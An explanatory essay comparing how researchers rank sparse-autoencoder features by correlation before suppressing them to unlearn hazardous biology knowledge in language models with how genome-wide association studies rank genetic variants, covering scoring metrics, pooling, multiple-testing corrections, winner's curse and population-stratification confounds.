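# Selecting model features by correlation before removing them: confounds, causal tests and side effects, with lessons from genetics

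## Selecting parts of a model by correlation, and the comparison with genetics

In machine learning, unlearning means making a trained model lose a particular piece of knowledge or ability while it keeps everything else. One reason for doing this is safety. Language models learn from collections of text, some of which could help a person build a biological weapon, and a developer may want to release a model without that knowledge. Most unlearning methods retrain the model, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An alternative is to leave the weights alone, find the parts of the model that become active on the dangerous subject, and suppress them whenever the model runs.

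Someone who wants a model to lose its knowledge of biological weapons has to decide which of its features to suppress. Features are units whose activity researchers can read and change. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a public catalogue page for one layer of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, lists 16,384 of them. Testing every feature means rerunning the model on a large set of questions each time, so researchers usually rank the features first and work from the top of the list.

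Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, selected features by correlation in a version of Gemma 2 2B tuned for conversation. They used a forget set of text related to bioweapons and a retain set of Wikipedia text, which represented what the model should keep. They discarded the features that fired too often on the retain set, ranked the rest by how often they fired on the forget set, and took the top 10, 20 or 50. With 10 to 20 features suppressed, the model failed a significant share of the hazardous-biology questions it had previously answered correctly. The side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing retraining method.

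Such rankings are common well beyond unlearning. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, call the practice statistical top-k selection and point out that it assumes features with higher scores will have stronger effects on the model. In their experiments this assumption often failed, and some partly random selections worked better than the top-ranked features.

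Geneticists have similarly ranked DNA variants by their correlation with a disease for about two decades. They have learned that the top-ranked variant is often not the one that affects the disease, and that disabling a gene tends to change more than the intended trait. Judging how far these lessons apply to language models requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

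A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that outputs one number for each token.

A single neuron often fires for several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to suppress just one of them, even though neurons look like natural targets because they come with the model. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both competitive sports and strategic competition. Such a neuron may fire on the Prisoner's Dilemma regardless of the prompt's moral content. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons. Silencing a neuron to remove one concept then also disturbs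 the others that share it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo the sharing. It learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, who trained the SAEs for Gemma 2, describe two parts. The encoder takes the activation vector x and turns it into a much longer list f:

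f = σ(E x + b)

E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative and small values to zero. Each entry fᵢ is the activation of one feature on one token, and "the feature fires" means that fᵢ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the list:

x̂ = D f + c

Every column dᵢ of the matrix D is a direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a constant c plus the sum of fᵢdᵢ over the features that fired. Training looks for the values of E, b, D and c that make the following quantity small:

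L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty λ for each feature that fired, which encourages sparsity. Older designs instead penalise the total size of the activations, and some designs keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. In the SAE that Farrell and colleagues applied to layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, about 59 of the roughly 16,000 features fire on an average token.

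One of their features, number 9163 from an SAE on an earlier Gemma model, fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its activation reached 10.88 in a sample from the hazardous-biology dataset and 2.6 in a sample of general web text of the same size, where it fired on passages about survival and advantage.

The people training the SAE chose its dictionary size of 16,384 (2 to the power 14), which doesn't measure how many concepts the model has. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models with dictionaries from about 16,000 entries to about a million. Both Gemma Scope papers use "latent" for a learned unit and reserve "feature" for the concepts that a model hypothetically represents. The unlearning literature uses "feature" more broadly, to cover both neurons and SAE latents.

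### Ablation, clamping and steering

The decoder is a sum, so changing one feature moves the activation vector along one line. Changing the activation of feature i from fᵢ to v shifts the reconstruction by (v − fᵢ)dᵢ. The common interventions differ mainly in their choice of v.

Ablation sets the activation to zero or to a neutral value such as its average. With v = 0 the shift is −fᵢdᵢ, which is the feature's own contribution with the sign reversed. The choice of replacement value matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared zeroing with resampling, which substitutes an activation from another input, and the results for the same neurons disagreed completely.

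Clamping fixes the activation at a chosen value, often a negative one. Farrell and colleagues set a feature to −c wherever it fired and left it alone elsewhere. The shift is −(c + fᵢ)dᵢ, which goes beyond removal because an SAE feature never takes a negative value by itself. With feature 9163 set to zero, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly with probability above 0.99. It settled on a wrong answer only when the feature was near −20.

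In its simplest form, steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction, x′ = x + αdᵢ, whether or not the feature was firing. A demonstration by Google PAIR strengthens a "cat" feature, decodes the modified feature list, and puts the result back into the model to amplify the concept in its response. Putting a reconstruction back worsens the model's predictions even if no feature is changed. For the layer 12 SAE, Neuronpedia gives a prediction loss of 3.05 with the reconstruction and 2.94 without it.

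These interventions test somewhat different things. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, point out that steering a few key features can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many features. Zeroing features removes a concept's influence completely only if the researcher has found all the features that carry it.

### Variants, genes and association studies

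A person's genome is a long string written in four chemical letters, and nearly everyone has two copies of it, one from each parent. Most of the string is the same in all people. A variant is a place where people differ, and the simplest kind is a change to a single letter. A gene is a stretch of the string that carries the instructions for making a molecule, usually a protein. Many variants lie outside genes. A trait is any characteristic researchers can record, such as height or a diagnosis of diabetes.

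A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests very many variants, one at a time, for correlation with a trait. As Wang and Huang (2022), in *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases*, explain, the usual model treats the trait as a sum:

trait = β × genotype + covariates + constant + error

The genotype is typically the number of copies of the variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and the covariates include age, sex and measures of ancestry. The study tests whether β differs from zero for each variant. With so many tests, some will be positive by chance, so geneticists require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial (2022), in *Open problems in human trait genetics*, explain that this threshold is the usual cut-off of 0.05 divided by a million, which is roughly the equivalent number of independent tests.

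Variants correlate with one another, so there are far fewer independent tests than variants. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium (LD) and usually express it as a Pearson coefficient, r. It arises because parents pass on DNA in long stretches. These stretches break and recombine between generations, but rarely between two variants that lie close together, so children tend to inherit both or neither.

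LD makes it hard to find the causal variant, the one that changes the trait, because hundreds or thousands of neighbours with no effect of their own can also get significant scores. The variant with the strongest association in a region, called the lead variant, may not be the causal one, and the study may not have tested the causal variant at all. Wang and Huang cite experiments suggesting that most variants with significant p-values have no detectable effect when researchers alter them. Statistical methods called fine-mapping estimate which of several correlated variants is causal.

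Altering the DNA gives more direct evidence. A knockout is an organism or cell in which researchers have disabled a gene. If the region around gene X correlates with a disease, and knocking out X changes the disease, then X plays a causal part. Wang and Huang caution that the knockout doesn't show what the original variant did. The variant might have cut the protein short, changed its shape, or disturbed an intermediate step in making it.

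Knockouts also tend to have wide effects. One gene or variant can affect several traits, which is called pleiotropy. Similarly, removing a gene can change the activity of other genes, as in experiments by Shi and colleagues described by the Luo Lab at Stanford. Grin2a and Grin2b code for two subunits of the same kind of receptor in the brain. In one type of cortical neuron, losing Grin2a raised the activity of genes involved in sending signals between neurons, while losing Grin2b raised the activity of genes for structural remodelling and membrane regulation.

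### The correspondences

| Genetics | Language models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Feature | A variant is there whoever measures it; an SAE feature is a product of training the SAE |
| Trait | Capability | Feature rankings often use the topic of a text in place of the capability |
| Linkage disequilibrium | Co-activation (features firing on the same text) | LD mostly links neighbours on the DNA; co-activation depends on the texts |
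| Knockout | Ablation | A knockout disables a whole gene; an ablation silences the same unit that the researcher ranked |
| Pleiotropy | Side effects on other capabilities | Extreme clamping can do damage unrelated to a feature's normal role |

The second row obscures the largest difference between the two methods. A GWAS records the trait itself in the same people whose DNA it analyzes. The ranking by Farrell and colleagues compares how often a feature fires on two kinds of text, without measuring how well the model answers questions. A high rank therefore shows that a feature is correlated with the subject of bioweapons, but not whether the model uses it to answer questions about them.

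Two laboratories that sequence the same person should find the same variants, but two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points can produce rather different dictionaries. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features, describes the overlap as low for most of the dictionary, though strong features replicate better. On that evidence, features are less reproducible than variants, which also makes a ranking of features less reliable.

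No published work appears to have compared genetic association studies with the ranking of model features in this way, though parts of the comparison exist. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the word "knockout", which *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) uses for replacing activations with zero or a reference average. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats ablation as one technique for both artificial and biological networks, and warns that it reveals only part of what a component does. Mechanistic Validity is perhaps the closest, since it judges SAE features by standards from other fields, but those fields are neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and the philosophy of science rather than genetics.

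Most work connecting the two fields has used neural networks to study DNA. Sharma, Durand and colleagues (2020), in *Deep interpretability for GWAS*, trained neural networks on genetic data and used an interpretability method to recover known risk factors for diabetes. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (2024) pursued the same idea with a wider set of methods. The reverse, applying lessons from genetics to the inside of a network, is best understood as a way to organise evidence and is not yet an established position in either field.

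### Where the causal structure differs

A correlation between A and B can arise because A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both. Genetics has the unusual advantage that people receive their variants at conception, before any trait develops, so a person's diabetes cannot have caused the variants that go with it. Brandes and colleagues allow for rare exceptions at the level of populations, such as people choosing partners who resemble them, but the main worry is a common cause. The standard example is ancestry, which affects both the variants a person inherits and the climate, diet and surroundings they grow up in.

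Family studies can partly solve this problem. A parent who carries one copy of a variant passes it on at random, with a probability of one half. If researchers also read the parents' DNA, they can compare children who received the variant with those who did not, without differences in ancestry confounding the comparison. Brandes and colleagues recommend family studies for this reason, although families are harder to recruit than unrelated people.

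Nothing comparable happens inside a language model. The model computes both its answer and each feature's activation from the same text, so the text is a common cause of both in every observation. A question about viruses will activate features for virology, academic prose and multiple-choice format, and it will also produce an answer about viruses. All of those features correlate with the answer, including any that the model doesn't use to produce it. Reverse causation is limited within a single pass, because later layers cannot affect earlier ones. In a long response, however, each new word becomes part of the text, so the model's output can then affect its features.

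Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same point about refusal, the tendency of a model to decline harmful requests. Even if activations at some layer accurately predict whether the model will refuse, an earlier layer may encode a different concept that influences both those activations and the refusal. Observation alone cannot exclude this, so it shows only that refusal can be predicted from the layer, not that the layer produces it. Researchers do not always keep to this distinction. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

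On correlation alone, a feature ranking is weaker evidence than a GWAS, but researchers can test causes more directly in a model than in a person. Geneticists cannot rerun a person's life with one letter of DNA changed, so they use cells, animals and laboratory assays. Wang and Huang note that the high-volume assays are an imperfect guide to human physiology, and that editing single letters in living organisms is still too slow to cover the genome. A researcher with access to a model's internals can run the same text twice, changing one feature the second time while holding the weights fixed, and compare the two answers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and manipulate a network's small-scale variables with perfect precision.

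Researchers can change a model precisely and still not know what the result means. According to Joshi and colleagues, an experiment on refusal shows that a certain intervention changes refusal under the conditions tested. Other parts of the model might produce the same behaviour, and the effect might vanish on a new kind of prompt. Testing also takes a lot of work, even with easy access to the model. Changing features one at a time may not affect a capability spread over several of them, and a dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs, before counting larger groups. Researchers therefore still need a ranking to decide where to start.

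## Scoring features against a concept

To rank features, researchers run the model on two sets of text, one about the target concept and one without it, and record every feature's activations. They then give each feature an association score, which measures how differently it activates on the two sets. There are several ways to compute this score, and they can rank different features highest.

Most of these scores use the same few quantities. For a given feature, let m_F and m_R be its average activation over all tokens in the forget set and the retain set, counting zero where it doesn't fire. Let p_F and p_R be the fraction of tokens in each set on which it fires.

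### Means and firing frequencies

The simplest score is the difference in mean activation:

c = m_F − m_R

In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) trained models on profiles of invented authors, then used this score to make the models forget those authors. They suppressed between 50 and 500 features per author, and suppressed higher-scoring features more strongly. The top feature kept about 2% of its activation, and the lowest-ranked selected feature kept all of it.

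A feature's mean activation depends on both how often it fires and how strongly, so a few very large activations can count for as much as many small ones. A high-scoring feature can also still fire on the retain set. Hatua and colleagues took the 2,048 features with the highest scores in GPT-2 Small and compared those active on forget text with those active on retain text. Depending on dictionary size, 89% to almost 100% of the features active on either set were active on both. In GPT-2 Large, the overlap fell from 90% to 47% as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 entries. They used a lenient test, counting a feature as active if it fired even once.

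The difference in firing frequency, p_F − p_R, ignores strength. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, an unlearning method, used a version of it that subtracts the number of retain tokens on which a feature fires from the number of forget tokens. They took the features with the largest differences and kept those that also passed a cutoff τ on a ratio:

ρ = A_F / (A_R + ε) ≥ τ

A_F and A_R are the feature's total activation on the forget and retain sets, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio alone would give a very large value to a feature that fires three times on the forget set and never on the retain set. Starting from the count difference removes such rarely firing features.

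To select features for bioweapons knowledge, Farrell and colleagues dropped those with p_R above a threshold, for example 0.01, and ranked the rest by p_F.

Karvonen and colleagues built the same rule into their standard unlearning test for SAEs. They try several thresholds and numbers of features and keep only the settings that leave accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, above 0.99. The SAE's score is the lowest accuracy among those settings on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge.

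This rule does not take activation strength into account, and its threshold is sharp. A feature that fires on 0.9% of retain tokens remains a candidate for removal, but one that fires on 1.1% is excluded, however often it fires on the forget set. The selection therefore depends heavily on which texts are used to represent the knowledge the model should keep.

### Scores that measure separation

A difference in means can be large simply because a feature's activations run large. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing by the spread:

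d = (mean on target texts − mean on other texts) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the variation within each set. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features with the highest d when they compared texts containing step-by-step reasoning with texts that had none. A feature that responds at a similar level to most target texts tends to have a higher d than one that responds strongly to only a few, because uneven responses increase s.

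The Pearson correlation between activation a and a label y is closely related:

r = Cov(a, y) / √(Var(a) · Var(y))

If the label has only two values, ranking the features by r or by d gives the same order. When the two sets are the same size, r is approximately d / √(d² + 4), which increases with d.

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen target text activates the feature more than a randomly chosen other text, with ties counting one half:

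AUC = P(a_F > a_R) + ½ P(a_F = a_R)

An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so stretching or compressing their scale doesn't change it. Ties matter a great deal because SAE features are usually at zero. For a feature that has the same strength whenever it fires, AUC reduces to ½ + (p_F − p_R)/2, which gives the same ranking as the difference in frequency.

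*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding concepts inside models, turns activations into yes-or-no values instead. It applies nine activation thresholds to each feature, calculates the Matthews correlation (a correlation between two yes-or-no variables) at each one, and keeps the best.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation Z reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

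The mutual information between a feature's activation and a concept is zero only if the two are independent, so it can detect relationships that a difference in means would miss, such as a feature that is moderately active on every target text but either silent or very active on the others. But mutual information has no sign, so a feature that falls silent on the target can score as high as one that fires on it. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, therefore ranked features by mutual information and then used the difference in means to decide which behaviour each feature was associated with. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) starts from the same ranking, but notes that good steering can require more than 50 features in a single layer, many of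 them redundant.

Some of these studies rank features against a label for what the model did, which is closer to a geneticist's trait than a text's topic is. Zhao and colleagues gave a model passages that contradicted what it had learned in training, and labelled each case by whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) recorded activations while the model wrote its answer and correlated them with whether the answer was correct.

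The choice of score sometimes makes little difference. Ma and colleagues repeated their selection with ROC-AUC and with a ratio of firing frequencies, and the three lists of 100 features overlapped substantially. Some of that overlap came from shared thresholds, since every feature on every list had to have a d of at least 0.3 and an AUC of at least 0.6.

### Scores for neurons

Most of these scores also work for neurons, but those based on firing need some changes. In many current models a neuron's output can be negative and is rarely exactly zero, so counting tokens above zero says little about whether the neuron is responding to anything. Averages can mislead too. A neuron that outputs +3 on half of the forget tokens and −3 on the other half has a mean of zero. One alternative is to compare average sizes regardless of sign:

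score = mean of |a| on the forget set / (mean of |a| on the retain set + ε)

The root mean square or the standard deviation can replace the mean of |a|. A high score is harder to interpret for a neuron, because when several concepts share a neuron, its score may come from only one of them.

### Three invented features

Suppose an SAE has three features. Feature A fires on the names of pathogens, B on descriptions of laboratory procedure, and C on scientific prose of any kind. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each feature fires at a fixed strength, and we treat every token as a separate observation when computing the scores.

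| | A: pathogen names | B: laboratory procedure | C: scientific prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget tokens on which it fires | 2% | 6% | 30% |
| Retain tokens on which it fires | 0.1% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Activation when it fires | 20 | 3 | 4 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Difference in firing frequency | 1.9 points | 5.5 points | 22 points |
| Cohen's d | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
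| ROC-AUC | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Ratio of firing frequencies | 20 | 12 | 3.75 |
| Rule with a 1% retain threshold | ranked second | ranked first | discarded |

A ranks above B on the difference in means because A fires so strongly, but below B on the difference in frequency because B fires three times as often on the forget set. C ranks first on both scores but fails the threshold rule because it fires on 8% of retain tokens. A researcher suppressing only one feature would pick C under five of the scores, A under the ratio, and B under the threshold rule.

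### Pooling over tokens

Features activate on individual tokens, but the label often applies to a whole passage or answer. Researchers then have to pool each feature's activations across the text into one number, usually the maximum or the mean.

Ma and colleagues took the maximum activation in each passage, so that repeating the same cue would not raise the passage's score. Repetition can raise a mean. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) points out that a mean also cannot distinguish steady, moderate activation from an occasional large spike. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, averages over each passage.

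Pooling can reverse the ranking of features. Maximum pooling counts a feature as firing on a passage if it fires on any token in it. If we divide the texts in the example into 200-token passages and assume that each feature fires independently from one token to the next, A fires on 98% of forget passages and 18% of retain passages, a difference of 80 points. B fires on practically all forget passages and 63% of retain passages, a difference of 37 points. C fires on nearly every passage in both sets, so its difference is close to zero. Ranking by the difference in firing frequency therefore gives A, B, C for passages, the reverse of the order for tokens. Real features tend to fire in bursts, which would weaken the effect, but longer passages would strengthen it. Mean pooling over passages of equal length does not change the difference in mean activation.

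The best pooling rule has varied between experiments. Cho and colleagues found that the maximum worked better than the mean for answers several tokens long. For long chains of reasoning they used the mean, because they also set the steering strength from the pooled value, and the maximum made it too high. *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE features to search documents, got slightly better results by summing activations than by taking the maximum. It attributes this to evidence in repeated weak activations, which the maximum discards.

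The largest comparison, *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), used whole activation vectors rather than single features. It tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three models. The best rule reached an average AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the common practice of using only the last token. The method used to turn the pooled activations into a concept direction made a much larger difference, about 0.15. This suggests that the pooling rule usually matters less than the scoring method, although the gap between those two pooling rules was 0.04 to 0.11 for moderately difficult concepts.

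### Testing thousands of features at once

With enough features, some will score well by chance. Suppose none of the 16,384 features in a dictionary is associated with a concept, and a researcher calls a feature significant if its p-value is below 0.01. About 164 features (16,384 × 0.01) will still pass, more than enough to fill a list of 50.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of at least one false positive by the number of tests. For a 5% chance, the threshold is 0.05 / 16,384, or about 3 in a million. The GWAS threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which comes from the same division, is about 60 times stricter. SAE features correlate with one another, as genetic variants do, so 3 in a million is probably stricter than necessary.

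Other corrections tolerate some false positives and limit their share of the list. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

Here k is the position in the sorted list, m is the number of tests and q is the tolerated share of false positives among the features that pass. Every feature up to position k passes. If 100 features pass with q = 0.1, on average no more than about 10 of them should be false, provided the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the same share with knockoffs (unrelated to gene knockouts), which are synthetic copies of the features that imitate the correlations among them but have no link of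 their own to the label. A real feature has to outperform its copy. The method requires estimating how all the features correlate, which is impractical for tens of thousands of them, so it first narrows the list to those with the largest average activation.

Ma and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, but the rule Farrell and colleagues used has no significance test. Adding one might not have changed much, because with enough text even tiny differences become significant. For example, a feature might fire on 1.2% of 176,000 forget tokens and 1.0% of 176,000 retain tokens. If the tokens were independent, the p-value for this difference would be about 1 in 100 million, which would pass even the GWAS threshold. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so that figure exaggerates the evidence, but the difference could easily be real. A correction for multiple testing removes features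 that differ by chance, but not those that differ for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Why the top scores are too high

Luck also inflates the scores of top-ranked features that have a real association, an effect geneticists call the winner's curse. Any measured score is the true value plus some error. Features at the top of a list tend to have both high true values and positive errors, so their scores will on average be lower on new data.

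The size of the bias depends on how close the true value is to the cutoff. Suppose a variant's true effect is 5 standard errors. The GWAS threshold is about 5.45 standard errors, so roughly a third of studies would detect the variant. Those studies would report an average effect of 6.1 standard errors, an overestimate of 22%. A variant with a true effect of 10 standard errors would pass the threshold almost every time, so its estimate would have almost no bias.

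When scoring features, the number of passages matters more than the number of tokens. If a researcher scores 16,384 features unrelated to the concept on 100 passages from each set, the highest Cohen's d will be around 0.56, conventionally a medium-sized effect, assuming roughly normal and independent errors. With 1,000 passages per set, it would be about 0.18. Taking the best of nine thresholds, as *MAxBench* does, adds another round of selection, which inflates the scores somewhat further.

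The remedy is to choose features on one set of texts and measure them on another. Guo and colleagues selected features using 7,063 prompts and measured effects on a separate 1,755. Fresh data corrects a feature's score, but even an accurate score measures only how strongly the feature is associated with the concept. Guo and colleagues prove that association alone does not in general determine what an intervention will do.

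### What a genetic ranking measures

Geneticists have studied which genes rank highest in association studies when the data are plentiful and the statistics are sound. In *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025) examined 209 measurable traits in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and proposed two properties that a ranking might ideally reflect.

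Importance is the size of a variant's effect on the trait under study. If α₁ is that effect, importance is α₁², so harmful and beneficial changes count alike. Specificity is the importance for that trait as a share of the importance for all traits that matter to survival and reproduction:

specificity = α₁² / Σ αₜ²

The same definitions apply to genes, with γ as the effect of disabling a gene. Suppose disabling one gene changes height by 2 units and one other trait by 1. Its importance for height is 4 and its specificity is 4/5. If disabling a second gene changes height and three other traits by 3 units each, that gene's importance for height is 9 but its specificity is only 1/4. The first gene is more of a "height gene", even though disabling the second changes height more.

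Association strength is not the same as either property, because it also depends on how common the variant is. In a large study, variants rank by the amount of variation in the trait that they account for:

strength ∝ 2α₁² p(1 − p)

where p is the variant's frequency. A variant with an effect of 1 and a frequency of 0.1% scores 0.002. One with a tenth of the effect, carried on half of all chromosomes, scores 0.005 and ranks higher, although its importance is a hundred times smaller. The rare variant makes a large difference to so few people that it explains little of the variation among everyone.

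Variants that disturb many traits tend to reduce survival or reproduction, so natural selection keeps them rare. Under the model that Spence and colleagues used, p(1 − p) is on average proportional to 1 / Σ αₜ². Substituting this into the formula for strength gives α₁² / Σ αₜ², which is specificity, so on average a GWAS ranks variants by specificity. But each variant's frequency also drifts by chance over generations, so the ranking varies widely around that average.

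Spence and colleagues compared GWAS with the burden test. Many variants that disable a gene are too rare to test individually, so a burden test groups all such variants in a gene and compares people who carry any of them with everyone else. It covers about 18,000 genes, so its significance threshold of 2.7 in a million is similar to the one for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

The two methods often rank different genes highest. Across 151 traits for which both methods had findings, burden tests supported 1,852 genes, counting a gene once for each trait it was linked to. About three quarters of these lay within a significant GWAS region, but only 480, or 26%, lay within a top-ranked one. Spence and colleagues set the number of top regions so that both methods selected equally many genes, and they chose wide regions, which makes overlap more likely. For height, the gene *NPR2* ranked second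 in the burden test, but its region ranked 243rd in the GWAS. The region around *HHIP* ranked third in the GWAS, with p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁵, but had almost no burden signal.

A GWAS can find associations that burden tests miss because it ranks variants, while burden tests rank genes. Disabling a gene affects every tissue that uses it, so a gene with many functions has low specificity and the variants that disable it stay rare. But a variant outside the gene may alter its activity in just one tissue, so the variant can be specific to height even if the gene is not. A GWAS will detect such a variant. Burden tests also favour long genes, which have more places for a disabling mutation and therefore more carriers, even though gene length has almost no relation to the size of the gene's effect.

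Neither method ranks by importance. Natural selection makes damaging variants rarer in genes with larger effects, and beyond a certain point the lower frequency cancels the larger effect. Among the genes under the strongest selection, Spence and colleagues found no significant correlation between importance and the strength of the burden signal. A simulated GWAS ranked variants with large effects almost randomly with respect to importance. Ranking by estimated effect instead of p-value doesn't solve the problem, because the most important genes have the fewest carriers and therefore the noisiest estimates. Adding up the contributions of all variants acting through a gene worked better, because even weak disturbances of an important gene have detectable effects.

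The evidence for specificity is less direct than the evidence that the rankings disagree. Nobody can measure a gene's effect on every relevant trait, so Spence and colleagues used a substitute, how concentrated the gene's activity is in the tissue that matters for the trait. For the nine traits they could match confidently to a tissue, genes whose activity was more concentrated in that tissue had stronger burden signals, as the theory predicts.

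### Firing frequency in place of variant frequency

The first half of this argument also applies to language models. If a feature shifts the model's answer by α whenever it fires, and it fires on a share p of prompts, it accounts for α²p(1 − p) of the variance in answers. The genetic formula has an extra factor of 2 because people have two copies of their DNA. A feature that fires on one prompt in a thousand can therefore determine the answer to that prompt and still be only weakly associated with answers overall.

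Firing frequency probably influences feature rankings even more than allele frequency influences GWAS results. A GWAS result depends partly on the effect α, but a score based only on a text's topic doesn't include α, and the rule used by Farrell and colleagues ranks the surviving features by frequency alone. A feature that fires only on a crucial step in making a pathogen more transmissible would rank below one that fires on every mention of a virus.

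The second half of the argument depends on natural selection, which has no obvious counterpart in a model. Selection makes variants with wide effects rare, which is the only reason a GWAS tends to favour specific ones. The nearest thing in an SAE is the penalty on firing during training, but that penalty doesn't depend on how the feature affects the model's answers. A feature that affects many capabilities can therefore fire constantly, and the scores won't rank it lower for its wide effects.

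The retain threshold can be seen as an attempt to impose specificity by hand. But it limits how often a feature fires on other subjects, while Spence and colleagues define specificity by the size of effects. A feature that fires on 0.5% of retain tokens passes a 1% threshold even if suppressing it would damage the model's other knowledge more than suppressing a feature that fires on 8% of them.

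## Confounds that enter through the comparison texts

A feature can separate two sets of texts because the sets differ in something other than the target concept. If every text about bioweapons is a research paper and every comparison text is an encyclopedia article, a feature for citations may separate them just as well as a feature for pathogens does. Collecting more texts of the same kinds won't help, because they will differ in citations too. Geneticists face this problem when the people in a study differ in ancestry, and they have developed ways to detect and correct for it.

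### Population structure in association studies

In *Beware the chopsticks gene*, Hamer and Sirota (2000) tell a parable about a researcher who asks several hundred students how often they use chopsticks and then compares their DNA. One genetic marker accounts for nearly half of the variation in chopstick use, and the result replicates at a second university. Two years later, the researcher learns that the marker belongs to an immune-system gene. The gene's versions differ in frequency between people of Asian and European descent, and these groups use chopsticks at different rates for cultural reasons. The association was highly significant and easy to replicate, but it had no biological meaning.

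Geneticists call this population stratification. It arises when a sample contains subgroups that differ in both the trait and the frequency of a variant. Hamer and Sirota point out that it can also hide a real association.

Price, Butler and colleagues (2008), in *Discerning the Ancestry of European Americans in Genetic Association Studies*, describe an association between height and a variant in the lactase gene, which affects whether adults can digest milk. The association had a p-value below one in a million in 2,189 European Americans. Both the variant and height vary between north-western and south-eastern Europe, and the researchers concluded that ancestry explained the association. Their first attempt to confirm this, in 368 of these people, failed because the 178 additional markers they read were not informative enough. A panel of 300 markers chosen to distinguish European ancestries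 did reveal the confounding. *Unappreciated subcontinental admixture in Europeans and European Americans* (2023) found the same association in other data, and it weakened after adjusting for ancestry.

The usual correction relies on principal components, the directions along which a dataset varies most. Price, Patterson and colleagues (2006), in *Principal components analysis corrects for stratification in genome-wide association studies*, proposed a method with three steps. They first compute the main axes of variation in everyone's DNA, which often follow geography, and find each person's position a on each axis. They then subtract from the genotype g and the trait y whatever that position predicts:

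g′ = g − γa

y′ = y − δa

Here γ and δ are slopes estimated by regression. The last step tests whether g′ and y′ are still correlated. In the parable, ancestry predicts both the marker and chopstick use, so little correlation would remain.

They tested the method on simulated studies in which 60% of the patients and 40% of the healthy controls came from one population, and the rest from another. One kind of variant had no effect on the disease but a frequency of 80% in the first population and 20% in the second. Without the correction, these variants passed the significance threshold 85% of the time. The correction reduced this to 0.01%, the rate expected by chance, while the share of real effects detected fell only from 51% to 49%.

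In a harder simulation, half of the patients came from a population that supplied no controls. The correction still prevented false positives, but it detected only 27% of real effects, the same as if the researchers had discarded the unmatched patients, because the data contained no controls to compare those patients with. Someone comparing research papers on bioweapons with encyclopedia articles on other subjects is in a worse position, because none of the texts has a counterpart in the other set.

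Even corrected studies can contain small biases that add up. From 2012 onwards, several papers reported that natural selection had made northern Europeans genetically taller than southern Europeans. Most of them relied on GIANT, a combination of 79 association studies with 253,288 participants. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (*Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, 2019) and Berg, Harpak and colleagues (*Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, 2019) repeated the analysis with UK Biobank data. Both groups found that the evidence for selection became much weaker or disappeared.

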